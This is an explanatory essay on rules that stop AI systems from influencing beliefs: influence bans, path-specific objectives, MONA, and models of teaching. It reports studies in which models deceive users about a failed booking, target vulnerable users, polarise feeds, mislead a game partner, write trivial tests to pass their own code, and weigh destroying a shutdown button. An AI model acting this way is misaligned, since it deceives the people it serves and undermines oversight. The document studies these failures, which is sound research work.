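# Why bans on influencing beliefs also block teaching, warnings and legitimate bluffing

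## What does it mean to forbid an AI from influencing beliefs?

A ban on influencing beliefs is a restriction meant to keep an AI system from manipulating people. Manipulation means illegitimate influence on someone's beliefs, wants or choices, but researchers don't agree on what makes influence illegitimate. A designer who needs a rule precise enough to train on can try restricting influence on beliefs directly, without defining manipulation.

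There are two main ways to forbid an AI from influencing beliefs. An influence ban is an objective or rule under which an AI gains nothing from effects it produces through other people's beliefs. A false-belief ban is a rule that an AI must not intentionally cause another agent to believe something false. The target is the person or agent whose beliefs could be affected. Targets are usually human, though *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) also applies the vocabulary of persuasion and deception to AI agents that steer other AI agents.

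### Why designers want such bans

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI uses reward signals to give each response a rating, called the reward. It then updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. These updates change the model's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A chatbot's policy determines how it replies to each message.

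Designers can rarely measure whether a system serves people well, so they reward something they can count, such as clicks, sales or thumbs-up ratings. A film service can raise its ratings by finding films that a viewer enjoys, but also by making the viewer easier to please.

OpenAI met a mild version of this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company blamed a combination of changes and thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, so the episode is only suggestive evidence.

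In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Over training, the model increasingly told them that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, the model played a therapist, and only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of their worst impulses. The model learned to identify those users from cues in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. Another language model played the users, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many real people are like that.

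With sales as the reward, the effect is smaller. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write pitches for real products and trained them on the reactions of simulated buyers. One trained model beat its untrained version in about 56% of contests, and real people later preferred its pitches at nearly the same rate (520 of 925 comparisons). The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative rise of 14% but an absolute rise of only about 0.3 percentage points. Across sales, election and social media tasks, the measured misbehaviour rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. Both exceptions came from one model, which spread less disinformation on social media after training.

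Of these cases, recommendation feeds come closest to influencing beliefs themselves. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user, drawn from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and earns reward for clicks. With left-wing users, the feed learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session working out their leanings, then show them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. It did this because the researchers had built the simulation so that exposure to the other side hardens people's views and makes them click more on their own side later. Whether real feeds polarise people is a separate question, but the algorithm learned to exploit this effect even though doing so meant fewer clicks early on.

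Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, think it is hopeless to design a reward that favours good beliefs and penalises bad ones on subjects like politics, since somebody would have to write down which opinions users ought to hold. They use the term "delicate state" for a part of the world that, like political opinion, is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They propose an influence ban instead, which stops the system from gaining anything by changing that state.

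The false-belief ban comes from the ordinary norm against deceiving people. Similar rules are already in use. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's list of the honesty traits it wants in its Claude models, which includes "non-deceptive" and "non-manipulative".

### Beliefs as probabilities

Here, a belief is a probability that guides action. Suppose a driver is heading for a bridge that may have collapsed. A detour adds 20 minutes to her trip, while driving to a collapsed bridge and turning back adds 60. If she gives probability *p* to the collapse, driving on adds 60*p* minutes on average, so the detour is better when *p* is above one third. At 2% she drives on. A warning sign raises her probability to 90%, and she takes the detour. The probability a person gives to a claim after seeing the evidence is called her posterior, and most of the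 influence at issue here works by moving the posterior far enough to change what she does.

A ban on causing false beliefs also needs a test for when somebody believes something false, because a probability of 2% is neither true nor false. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition based only on conduct. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. The driver who thinks there is a 2% chance that the bridge has collapsed drives on, as she would if she could see it standing, and she would turn off if she could see the gap. By this definition she believes that the bridge stands, and her belief is false if it has collapsed.

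This definition works for machines as well as people because it can be applied without knowing what the target is thinking. It is also coarse, because by this test someone who raises the driver's estimate from 2% to 20% has not changed her belief.

### An effect is not an incentive

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) informally defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. A system can influence beliefs without having an incentive to influence them. For example, a weather service rewarded only for accurate forecasts changes its readers' beliefs but has no incentive to do so, because their beliefs don't affect the weather.

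A system can also have an incentive to change people and never act on it, perhaps because it had too little training to learn how. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose testing whether a feed acts on such an incentive by comparing it with the feed that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations could not alter anyone's preferences. If the two would recommend different things, the real feed is exploiting its power over its users.

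An influence ban removes an AI's incentive to change people's beliefs, but its actions may still change them. One way to write the ban into training is a path-specific objective, a training goal that counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state, such as a user's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this does not stop people's minds from changing. They tested such objectives on a simulated feed whose users grow fonder of whatever they see. Users' tastes drifted less than under ordinary training, but they still drifted, as they did even when a feed chose articles at random. The researchers also describe a harder case, in which the article that a user would find most interesting today will also radicalise him. A feed that gains nothing from radicalising him will still show him the article because it interests him most.

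### Where the two bans part ways

In this example, an AI sells shares in a savings fund and earns a reward of 1 for each sale. The fund pays 4% a year, but the customer thinks it pays 2%. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| What the AI does | What the customer then believes | Chance of a sale | Expected reward, no ban | Expected reward, influence ban | False-belief ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
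| Stays silent | 2% (false) | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | allows it |
| Shows audited accounts | 4% (true) | 30% | 0.3 | 0.1 | allows it |
| Invents a return of 12% | 12% (false) | 60% | 0.6 | 0.1 | forbids it |

Without a ban, the AI earns the most by lying. Under the influence ban, it earns only what it would have if the customer's belief were the same as after silence, so all three actions earn the same. The ban treats true and false beliefs alike. It removes the incentive to lie but doesn't prohibit lying, and an AI with no reason to prefer one action might still take any of them.

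The false-belief ban applies only to the bottom row. The AI may still profit from the accounts, because what the customer learns from them is true. The AI may also stay silent and leave him with a false belief, because he already held it.

A ban on causing false beliefs applies to the beliefs an AI causes, whatever words it uses. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. If the speaker means to convince you that your flight is likely to crash, and succeeds, they have broken the ban even though everything they said was true.

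Neither ban mentions harm, but the law sometimes does. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*).

### Eight test cases

Eight examples will serve as test cases for any proposed rule. The influencer can be a person or an AI in nearly all of them, since software can teach sums, play poker or help somebody hide. Most people would call these six legitimate:

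- The bridge warning. A navigation assistant learns that a bridge has collapsed and tells a driver who is heading for it. She believes the warning and takes another road.
- The arithmetic lesson. A pupil thinks that 7 × 8 is 54. A tutor lays out seven rows of eight counters and has him count them, and he now believes that the answer is 56.
- The trial results. A patient refuses a drug for high blood pressure because he thinks it does nothing. His doctor shows him a trial in which patients on the drug had a third fewer strokes than patients on a placebo, and he changes his mind.
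- The poker bluff. A player with a worthless hand bets heavily so that her opponent will think it is strong. He folds, and she takes the pot.
- The false trail. A gang has threatened to kill a witness before a trial. She buys a train ticket to a northern city, lets the gang find out, and travels south.
- The surprise party. Friends tell a woman that they are taking her out for a quiet dinner for three. Forty people are waiting at the restaurant.

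Most people would call the other two manipulative:

- The invented return. A seller tells a client that a fund has earned 12% a year for a decade. The seller made the figure up, and the client puts in his savings.
- The conspiracy feed. A video feed earns reward for clicks, and people who believe in conspiracies click more than people who don't. Over some months it steers a user with no such beliefs towards them, one recommendation at a time, and he becomes a believer and a heavy clicker.

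The two groups are awkwardly alike. A tutor paid by results gains from changing what the pupil believes, just as the feed gains from changing what its users believe. The poker player, the witness and the party's hosts all try to make somebody believe something false, as does the seller of the fund.

Some researchers have accepted this consequence and counted all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them, and that some systems are useful only because of that influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns policymakers that measures to limit the harm from manipulation will probably also restrict good uses of AI in education, emotional support and commerce.

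The question is whether any rule can allow the first six cases but exclude the invented return and the conspiracy feed. A designer must also be able to write the rule into an objective, in terms that a training process can score or a monitor can check. "Do not manipulate people" fails that requirement as it stands, because it leaves the scorer to decide what manipulation is.

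## Why does removing the incentive to change beliefs also stop warnings and lessons?

To train an AI not to influence beliefs, designers must build the ban into the score that training increases. Farquhar and colleagues do this with path-specific objectives. A designer marks the parts of the world that the AI must not use as a means to its goals, checks whether the AI could benefit from changing them, and scores every action as if it had left them unchanged. When people's beliefs are among those parts, warnings and lessons earn no credit, because their whole value comes from changing what someone believes.

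### What makes a state delicate

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into two parts. The robust state, *S*, contains everything the AI may freely use to reach its goal, and the delicate state, *Z*, contains what it may not. They call a state delicate if it is subtle (hard to reward well) and manipulable.

A state can be subtle for several unrelated reasons. There may be no right ranking to enforce, as with political opinions, or the ranking may be too vague for designers to write down. An AI may be able to alter the mechanism that delivers its reward and so avoid a penalty for tampering. The law may forbid the aim, as when a trading system tries to move a market price. Designers may also deliberately leave something out because it is someone else's responsibility, just as a judge applies the law and ignores the political consequences.

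The method keeps people safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. They concede that stability is hard to prove for anything.

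A stable belief can also be false, as when the driver heading for the collapsed bridge remains sure that it is standing.

The driver's belief about the bridge is manipulable but hardly subtle, since anyone can say that she should think it has collapsed if it has. The framework does not require a designer to treat that belief as delicate. But an assistant will touch on roads and politics in the same sentence. If it tells the driver that the bridge fell because the council skipped its inspections, she learns something about her route and something about how to vote. Farquhar and colleagues admit that it is often unclear how to divide a real situation into the nodes of a diagram, and they call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision.

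Exempting some beliefs also restores the whole incentive to change them. If beliefs about roads are exempt and a petrol station on the detour pays the assistant a commission, the assistant gains by reporting a collapse that never happened. An influence ban avoids this by putting everything the target believes into *Z*.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

The test for incentives comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. It uses a causal influence diagram, a graph with one kind of node for the agent's decisions, another for its rewards and a third for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. For the navigation assistant, the diagram contains this chain:

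message → driver's belief → her route → reward

Another arrow runs straight from the message to the reward, because speaking costs the assistant a little, say for interrupting her.

Roughly, an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a node if being able to set that node separately would change how much reward it could get. The diagram allows such an incentive if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the node to the reward, but whether the agent has it depends on the numbers. Without such a path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive.

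In the diagram, a path runs through the driver's belief, so the assistant can have an incentive to change it. This incentive is why an assistant with ordinary training would warn her. But the same diagram also describes an assistant that lies to her about a safe bridge, because nothing in it depends on whether the message is true. Cutting the arrow from message to belief therefore removes the incentive to warn her along with the incentive to lie.

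Farquhar and colleagues also use the test to define intent. They say an agent intentionally influences a state if it has an incentive to influence that state and does influence it. An AI trained with the path cut may therefore change many people's beliefs without intending to.

### Scoring an action with the belief held fixed

Under ordinary training, the score of an action is the total reward that follows from it, by whatever route. The path-specific objective changes one ingredient. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

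score(*a*) = *U*(*π*, *a*, *Z*(*ā*), *ε*)

- *U* is the total reward.
- *a* is the action under evaluation, such as warning the driver.
- *π* is the policy that the AI expects to follow in later steps.
- *ā* is the default action, often silence.
- *Z*(*ā*) is the delicate state as it would have been if the AI had taken the default action.
- *ε* stands for all the chance events, which stay the same whichever action is under evaluation.

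Ordinary training would use *Z*(*a*) where this formula uses *Z*(*ā*). The formula still counts the action's direct effects and its effects through the robust state, but it takes people's beliefs from an imagined world in which the AI took the default action instead. The full definition also subtracts the reward of the default action, but that amount is the same for every *a*, so it doesn't change which action is best.

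The designer has to work out *Z*(*ā*). Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate how the delicate state would develop under a policy the designer trusts. A designer who can't do that can use a rule of thumb for how the state tends to change by itself, or freeze it at its present value. With any of these methods, the incentive comes back if the value depends, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated.

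All of this needs a good model of the person, which is hard to get, partly because beliefs are hard to observe. When effects run over more than one step, no experiment can measure the score without further assumptions. This is because the robust state after the first step affects the reward both directly and through the delicate state, and the formula requires it to follow from *a* along one route and from *ā* along the other.

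### Barging past a person, and a feed that still drifts

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method on a small puzzle in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The ice cream is worth 10 if the agent takes the short route and only 1 if it takes the longer, slower one. A person is standing in the short route, beside a river, and the agent can push them into the water.

With ordinary training, the agent barges, takes the short way and gets 10 points. With the path-specific objective, its score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, whatever the agent has done. Taking the short way would then earn nothing, which makes barging pointless, so it walks the long way for 1 point. The researchers then scored both agents on a measure that neither had trained on, which deducts 11 points for barging. The ordinary agent got −1 and the path-specific agent got 1.

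The path-specific agent still responds to the person's position when something else changes it. In another run, the researchers gave the agent a one-in-ten chance of moving randomly at each step. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident, then took the short route because it was open. Its average reward rose to 1.43, while its score with the penalty fell to 0.9.

An assistant under an influence ban works around the driver's ignorance of the collapse, just as it works around the person on the path. If a road sign tells her about the collapse, the assistant can plan on her taking the detour, but it has no incentive to tell her itself.

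The simulated feed whose users grow fonder of whatever they see is closer to real influence on people. It shows ten types of article to ten types of user and earns 1 for each click, and users who click come back more often. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring feeds replace the worst, so a feed that makes its users' tastes easier to predict gets copied. Farquhar and colleagues treated tastes as delicate and loyalty as robust because they thought a feed could fairly win people's loyalty by serving them well.

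Three new ways of scoring each feed were designed to remove the incentive. The first counted the clicks the feed would have got from users with their original tastes. The second used the tastes users would have had after random recommendations, and the third assumed that each user came to like their favourite topic slightly more at each step. All three slowed the drift in tastes by about the same amount. The feeds predicted clicks about as well as before, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer.

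Some drift remained because a feed that predicts well keeps showing people the same topic, which changes them even when nobody gains from the change. Farquhar and colleagues credit *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) with the general warning that an agent with no incentive to control a state can still push it systematically if the state is statistically linked to the agent's reward.

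Useful influence can also survive as a side effect. The drift continued because showing articles still earned the feed clicks. A warning will survive an influence ban only if the assistant is rewarded for giving it in a way that doesn't depend on the driver's belief.

### The bridge warning in numbers

Suppose the assistant's only reason to speak is to change what the driver believes. It loses 100 points if the driver goes on to the collapsed bridge and 1 point if it speaks, and the detour itself carries no penalty. The driver takes the detour only if warned. These invented figures measure the assistant's reward, not minutes as in the earlier version of the example.

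| Objective | Warn her | Stay silent | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1 | −100 | Warn |
| Belief path cut, silence as default | −101 | −100 | Stay silent |
| Belief path cut, warning as default | −1 | 0 | Stay silent |

With the ordinary objective, the assistant loses 1 point by warning the driver but avoids losing 100. Once the designer cuts the belief path and makes silence the default, the score is calculated as though nobody had told her anything. In that calculation, she drives on and the assistant loses 100 points whether or not it speaks, so speaking only loses it 1 more point.

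Making warning the default doesn't fix this. The score is then calculated as if the driver had already heard the warning, so she takes the detour whether or not the assistant speaks. Silence earns 0 and speaking earns −1, so the assistant learns to keep quiet. The real driver, who hasn't been warned, goes on to the bridge.

Silence scores 1 point higher than warning her, whatever default is chosen. The reward has two parts, a penalty for speaking and a penalty for her route. Her route depends on her belief, which the formula holds fixed, so the route penalty is the same whatever the assistant does. For example, if the default includes a 30% chance that she hears about the bridge on the radio, warning her scores −71 and silence scores −70.

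If speaking took no effort, warning her, staying silent and assuring her that the bridge was fine would all tie, as the seller's three actions did in the savings example.

Jessica Taylor worked out an earlier version of the method in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), crediting the original idea to Chris Olah. Her version fills in the state that the AI's own policy produces, rather than a separate default. A policy passes if no other action would do better given that state.

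She tries it on an AI that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. The AI can shut down at once, press the button itself and then shut down, make ten paperclips (after which people press the button), or destroy the button and make nine. If nobody presses the button, the AI scores one point per paperclip. If somebody does, shutting down at once scores 10, pressing the button scores 5, and the other two actions score 0. The only policy that passes the test is to shut down at once half the time and make ten paperclips the other half. The button is then pressed half the time, so each of those actions averages 5. Destroying the button would average 4.5, so the AI leaves it alone, as a designer would hope.

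The same rule still stops the navigation assistant from warning drivers. If it always warned, drivers would already be warned, so silence would score 0 and a warning −1. If it never warned, silence would score −100 and a warning −101. Silence scores higher in both cases, so only the policy of never warning passes.

### A game the agent can win only by informing

Sahbane and colleagues encountered the problem in a two-player game. The agent sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Its partner cannot see the number and has to bet on it after receiving a signal from the agent. The agent earns points when the partner bets correctly, but one time in ten, a second variable that only the agent can see makes a particular wrong bet earn the agent more points.

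The agent therefore has two sensible ways to play. It can always signal the true number, or it can signal the true number nine times in ten and mislead its partner the other time. Either way, the signal is true often enough that the partner does best to follow it. Without any restriction, the agent learned to mislead.

Sahbane and colleagues then applied a path-specific objective by cutting the arrow from the agent's signal to the partner's bet. The agent could earn reward only through that arrow, so every policy now scored the same and the agent learned nothing. It did not deceive its partner, but the partner had to guess among three numbers.

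Cutting the path makes the partner less likely to win. The partner wins every bet with an honest agent and 90% of bets with the deceptive one. With the path cut, the agent's signal carries no information, and the partner wins only one bet in three. A partner would therefore choose the agent that sometimes lies over the one with the path cut.

The game is tiny, and the researchers, who call their examples simplistic, kept the partner's strategy fixed throughout. But the result does not depend on how well the training went, since an agent that can get reward only by informing its partner has nothing to learn once that reward is removed. Sahbane and colleagues write in their introduction that under such an objective "the agent will not persuade, teach, or coordinate with the human". Their alternative, a monitor that replaces deceptive policies during training, did keep the honest signals.

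The tutor also loses the incentive to teach arithmetic. Suppose a tutor earns a point for every exam question the pupil gets right, but the score is calculated as if the pupil still believed that 7 × 8 = 54. Laying out seven rows of eight counters then takes time and earns no points. A doctor also gains nothing by showing her patient the trial results, because her score is calculated as if the patient still refused the drug.

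The bluff, the false trail and the surprise party all work by giving someone a mistaken belief, so removing the incentive to change beliefs removes the reason for them too. It also removes the reason for the invented return and the conspiracy feed, which the ban was meant to stop. Because an influence ban gives the same answer in all eight test cases, it can't distinguish the legitimate ones from the others.

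Removing the incentive can still be a reasonable choice for a particular product. A feed serves purposes other than changing its users' politics, and the simulated feeds lost little accuracy without the incentive. The loss is greatest for systems meant to inform people, such as tutors, medical assistants and the navigation assistant.

### Penalising change instead of ignoring it

An influence ban makes an AI indifferent to changes in people's minds. A designer could go further and penalise the changes. Max Harms, who works on AI systems that accept correction from the people in charge of them, used such a penalty as a stopgap. He wanted a formula that rewards an AI for giving a person more power over what happens, without letting it do so by changing what the person wants. So he multiplied the gain in power by a score for how similar the person's likely values under the AI's policy are to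 those they would have had under the inaction policy. The score is 1 if the values match and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

Harms objected to his own measure because it discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection, even through something as harmless as talking about the history of philosophy. He still used it for toy problems because he knew of nothing better.

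Harms also accepts that the measure interferes with protecting people. Suppose that a cult would have recruited a man if the AI had done nothing. Under the inaction policy, he would have a cult member's values, so an AI that keeps him out of the cult loses points for the difference. At the extreme, the AI might recruit him itself. Harms suggests comparing the man with how he would be if the AI froze for a minute, which removes most of this problem because a minute is rarely long enough for anybody else to change him. The AI would still lose points for the philosophy lesson if the lesson changed someone's values quickly. Harms has since abandoned the whole formula because of a separate flaw in the part that measures power.

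His penalty applies only to changes in values, so it would not penalize the bridge warning, because the driver wants to arrive safely both before and after hearing it. If the same penalty applied to beliefs, it would be harsher than an influence ban, because the assistant would lose points for warning her even if speaking itself carried no penalty.

### What has carried over to language models

The path-specific experiments used small simulated agents. More recent work on language models also involves cutting a path, but at another point, and the results for warnings are different.

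*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a training method meant to stop agents from using an early step to rig a later one. The method rewards the agent only for its current step. In one experiment, a language model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. Under MONA, an easy test brings the model no advantage later. The model trained this way scored lower on the measured reward than the ordinarily trained model but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

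An agent that cares only about its current step would normally have no foresight. To supply some, an overseer adds a second reward for each action, based on an estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. Like the earlier work, the paper analyses this set-up with a causal influence diagram. It proves that the agent has a control incentive over the present state and rewards but none over later ones.

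The assistant can still have an incentive to warn the driver about the bridge after this cut if the overseer knows about the collapse. The overseer then expects a loss of 100 points if the assistant stays silent and no loss from a warned driver. Warning scores −1 and silence −100, as under the ordinary objective. The driver's belief affects the score again, through the overseer's forecast of how she will act on it.

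But the assistant can now gain by manipulating the forecast. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater think its action will turn out well. They also say that their method can't stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear, because that takes only one step. If the person receiving a message also rates it, as with thumbs-up buttons, the agent has the same incentive as before to influence that person's beliefs. The agent will also miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, and the researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

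Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose a system that assigns probabilities to statements and is never rewarded for what its answers bring about. Its training uses a fixed body of data, and nobody may choose between versions of it based on what happened after people used them. They call such training consequence-invariant. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training includes no preference about those effects. The proposal is theoretical. Its proofs depend on assumptions about training, and it does not specify the algorithm that would sort the raw data into facts and mere claims.

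This predictor does better than the agent in the informing game because it is rewarded directly for accuracy. If the driver asks whether the bridge is standing, it should give a low probability, and the driver can act on that. But it has no incentive to raise the matter unasked, and a driver who doesn't suspect a collapse won't ask. Bengio and colleagues leave all initiative to separate code around the predictor, and people can inspect that code's criteria. The code may weigh consequences, and its main check withholds any answer that looks too much more harmful than giving none. Because the check compares answers with silence, it can never reject silence. Someone would have to write a further rule for when the system should speak first.

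The third cut protects the model itself from other people's influence. *Resist and Update* (2026) tries to stop a chatbot from abandoning a correct answer because the user is annoyed, while still letting it abandon a wrong answer when the user produces a proof. While the model answers, the method holds part of its internal state to a reference taken from a counterfactual run of the same model. In the paper's own tests, this let the model resist pressure and still update on evidence, which cruder ways of steering the model failed to do. Combining the two runs into one weakened the effect.

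An influence ban lacks that separation, and achieving it took two things that the navigation assistant doesn't have. The researchers had to distinguish evidence from pressure before they could block only one, which is difficult because a user who disagrees usually supplies both. They also needed access to the inside of the mind under pressure so that they could run it again under other conditions and hold part of its state fixed, which nobody can do with a driver.

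## Can an AI teach well without a stake in what the learner believes?

An influence ban leaves an AI tutor with no reason to teach. Designers could try to restore that reason without also giving the tutor a reason to manipulate. They could reward it for what it says, reward it for making the pupil's beliefs accurate, stop it only when it deceives, or reward it only for answers that nobody reads.

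The arithmetic lesson is a better test of these repairs if the pupil's mistake has a cause. Suppose he has swapped two products, so he thinks that 7 × 8 is 54 and 6 × 9 is 56. If a tutor corrects only the first answer, the pupil will believe that both products are 56, and he may well swap them again next week.

### Rewarding the message

One fix keeps the ban and adds a separate reward for the message itself. A judge, either a person or another AI, scores what the tutor said for accuracy and relevance. The judge never looks at the pupil, so the tutor can't get a higher score by changing what the pupil believes.

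A tutor marked on the accuracy of its answers has a reason to say "7 × 8 is 56". Laying out seven rows of eight counters would get the same marks and take longer. Asking the pupil what 6 × 9 is would reveal that the pupil has swapped the answers to 7 × 8 and 6 × 9, but it would get no marks for accuracy, because a question is neither true nor false. The tutor therefore has no reason to find out that the pupil is confused.

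Checking only whether sentences are literally true also misses what people infer from them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, give the example of a friend who says he ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator. That is true even if he ate all of it, but listeners will expect leftovers. To catch misleading statements like this, the judge has to predict what a listener will believe.

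A judge could go further and mark how much each message is likely to help this particular pupil. The tutor would then look for confusion where the judge expects it. It would earn marks for asking about 6 × 9 if the judge knows that children often confuse it with 7 × 8, but nothing for discovering a mistake the judge has never seen. The tutor would also gain by impressing the judge, as the agent in MONA does by impressing its overseer.

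### Choosing an example for its effect

Psychologists who model teaching treat the effect on the learner as the whole basis for choosing what to say. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, start from older models of learning, in which examples turn up more or less at random. Somebody teaching the word "cat" might point at any object in the room and say whether it is a cat, or might point at any one of the cats. The teacher in their model instead works out what the learner would conclude from each example, and favours the examples that lead to the right conclusion:

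P_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ P_learner(*h* | *d*)^*α*

Here *h* is the rule the teacher wants to convey and *d* is an example. The left side is the probability that the teacher picks that example, and P_learner is the probability the learner would give the rule after seeing the example. The exponent *α* sets how much the effect on the learner matters. At zero, the teacher picks at random, regardless of that effect. As *α* grows, the teacher picks the most effective example more reliably.

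Suppose a tutor has cards numbered 1 to 10 and wants to teach a pupil the rule "even numbers" by showing him one card that fits it. The pupil thinks "even numbers" and "multiples of four" are equally likely, and drops a rule when a card contradicts it. Showing him 2, 6 or 10 rules out "multiples of four", while 4 or 8 leaves him at 50% because those cards fit both rules. If the tutor picks one of the five even cards at random, the pupil's probability for the right rule averages 80%. If the tutor picks each card in proportion to the probability it would give the right rule (*α* = 1), the average is 87.5%, and with a very large *α* it is close to 100%. All five cards are accurate and relevant, so a judge who scores only those qualities would reward them equally.

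Indifference does more damage if the pupil assumes that his tutor is trying to help. In Shafto and colleagues' model, the learner makes this assumption and reasons backwards from the teacher's choice. A teacher with *α* = 1 would show a 4 one time in eight if the rule were "even numbers", and half the time if it were "multiples of four". A pupil who sees a 4 and trusts his teacher therefore gives "even numbers" only a 20% chance. If the tutor picked the card blindly, the pupil would have done better to stay at 50%.

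There is some evidence that learners make this assumption very early. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy under one container while calling a ten-month-old's name and looking back and forth between the child and the container. When the adult then hid the toy under a second container in full view, the children tended to keep searching under the first. They made this mistake significantly less often when the adult had given no such signals. In Shafto and colleagues' own three experiments, adults played teacher and learner in games with different kinds of concept, and the model fitted their behaviour well.

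Demonstrations work in a similar way. Ho and colleagues distinguish planning to change the world from planning to change what an observer believes. A father who shows his daughter how to tie her shoes does both. He moves slowly, exaggerates, and repeats the important steps, none of which would help if he only wanted the shoes tied. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people systematically changed how they performed a task when they were teaching it.

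A teacher must also choose between showing and telling. In the teaching game from *Show or Tell?* (2020), verbal explanations suffered more than demonstrations when teacher and learner perceived things differently, but demonstrations were less likely to convey fine distinctions. Whether the arithmetic pupil needs counters or a verbal explanation therefore depends on him, and a tutor with no stake in what he believes has no reason to choose well.

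### Byrnes's argument about explanation

These models describe how people teach, but an AI might not have to teach the same way. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that it must when the idea is new and unintuitive.

Byrnes considers an AI that gives people relevant information but has no preference about what they end up wanting. He thinks this proposal has a lot going for it, because it fits the common intuition that information is less manipulative if nobody shaped it to push people one way. But he expects the most important job of advanced AI to be discovering true things and explaining them to people, and an AI that didn't care what people believed afterward would do that badly. He would rather have something like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused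 and plans how to set them straight. This planning aims to change people's beliefs, and Byrnes adds that it will also affect what they want, because beliefs and desires are entangled.

The argument is strongest for an idea that nobody has explained before. The explainer has to guess where the listener will go wrong, try an explanation, see whether it worked and try another if it didn't. That requires a standard for success, and the obvious one is that the listener now understands.

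The argument that a teacher needs a stake in what the learner believes is weaker for arithmetic. A textbook has no such stake, yet children learn their multiplication tables from textbooks, because the person who wrote the book chose the examples for their effect. A language model trained only to imitate good tutors could lay out counters and ask about 6 × 9 without gaining anything from what the pupil believes, because the tutors it imitates would already have worked out which questions help. But imitation can't supply an explanation that no teacher has yet found, and those are the explanations Byrnes is worried about. He offers no opinion on language models.

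A commenter on the essay raised a different problem. Someone who sincerely believes a conspiracy theory also wants you to understand it, and he can't tell by introspection that he differs from the nerd. Wanting the listener to understand improves explanations of false ideas as well as true ones.

### Rewarding accurate beliefs

If an AI needs a stake in the learner's beliefs to teach, designers could give it that stake but none in what the beliefs lead to. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested something similar, in which the AI would mostly influence beliefs only on questions people had asked, without considering what those beliefs lead to. In the navigation assistant's diagram, the designer would cut the arrows from the driver's belief to her route and from her route to the reward, and attach a new reward to the belief itself.

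The reward could be −(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability that the pupil gives to the right answer. If he gives 56 a probability of 10%, the tutor scores −0.81, and if a lesson raises that to 90%, it scores −0.01. When the reward also covers 6 × 9, the tutor gains from asking about it and finding that he has swapped the two answers. The navigation assistant would warn the driver, since it is now rewarded when she knows about the collapse. It would also have no reason to invent a collapse for a petrol station's commission, because its reward no longer depends on her route.

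But political beliefs are as hard to score as before, and even with plain facts, someone has to decide which beliefs count. If they all count equally, the assistant gains as much by telling the driver the colour of the bridge as by telling her that it has collapsed. Weighting beliefs by importance solves that, but a fact about a bridge is important because of what drivers will do when they know it, so the designer has to think about the consequences even though the AI doesn't.

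An AI could also improve the score by changing the world to match the belief. If a driver wrongly thinks a bridge is closed, the AI could phone in a bomb threat so that the police close it. A designer can prevent this by scoring the driver's belief against the world as it was before the AI acted, though the belief may then be out of date.

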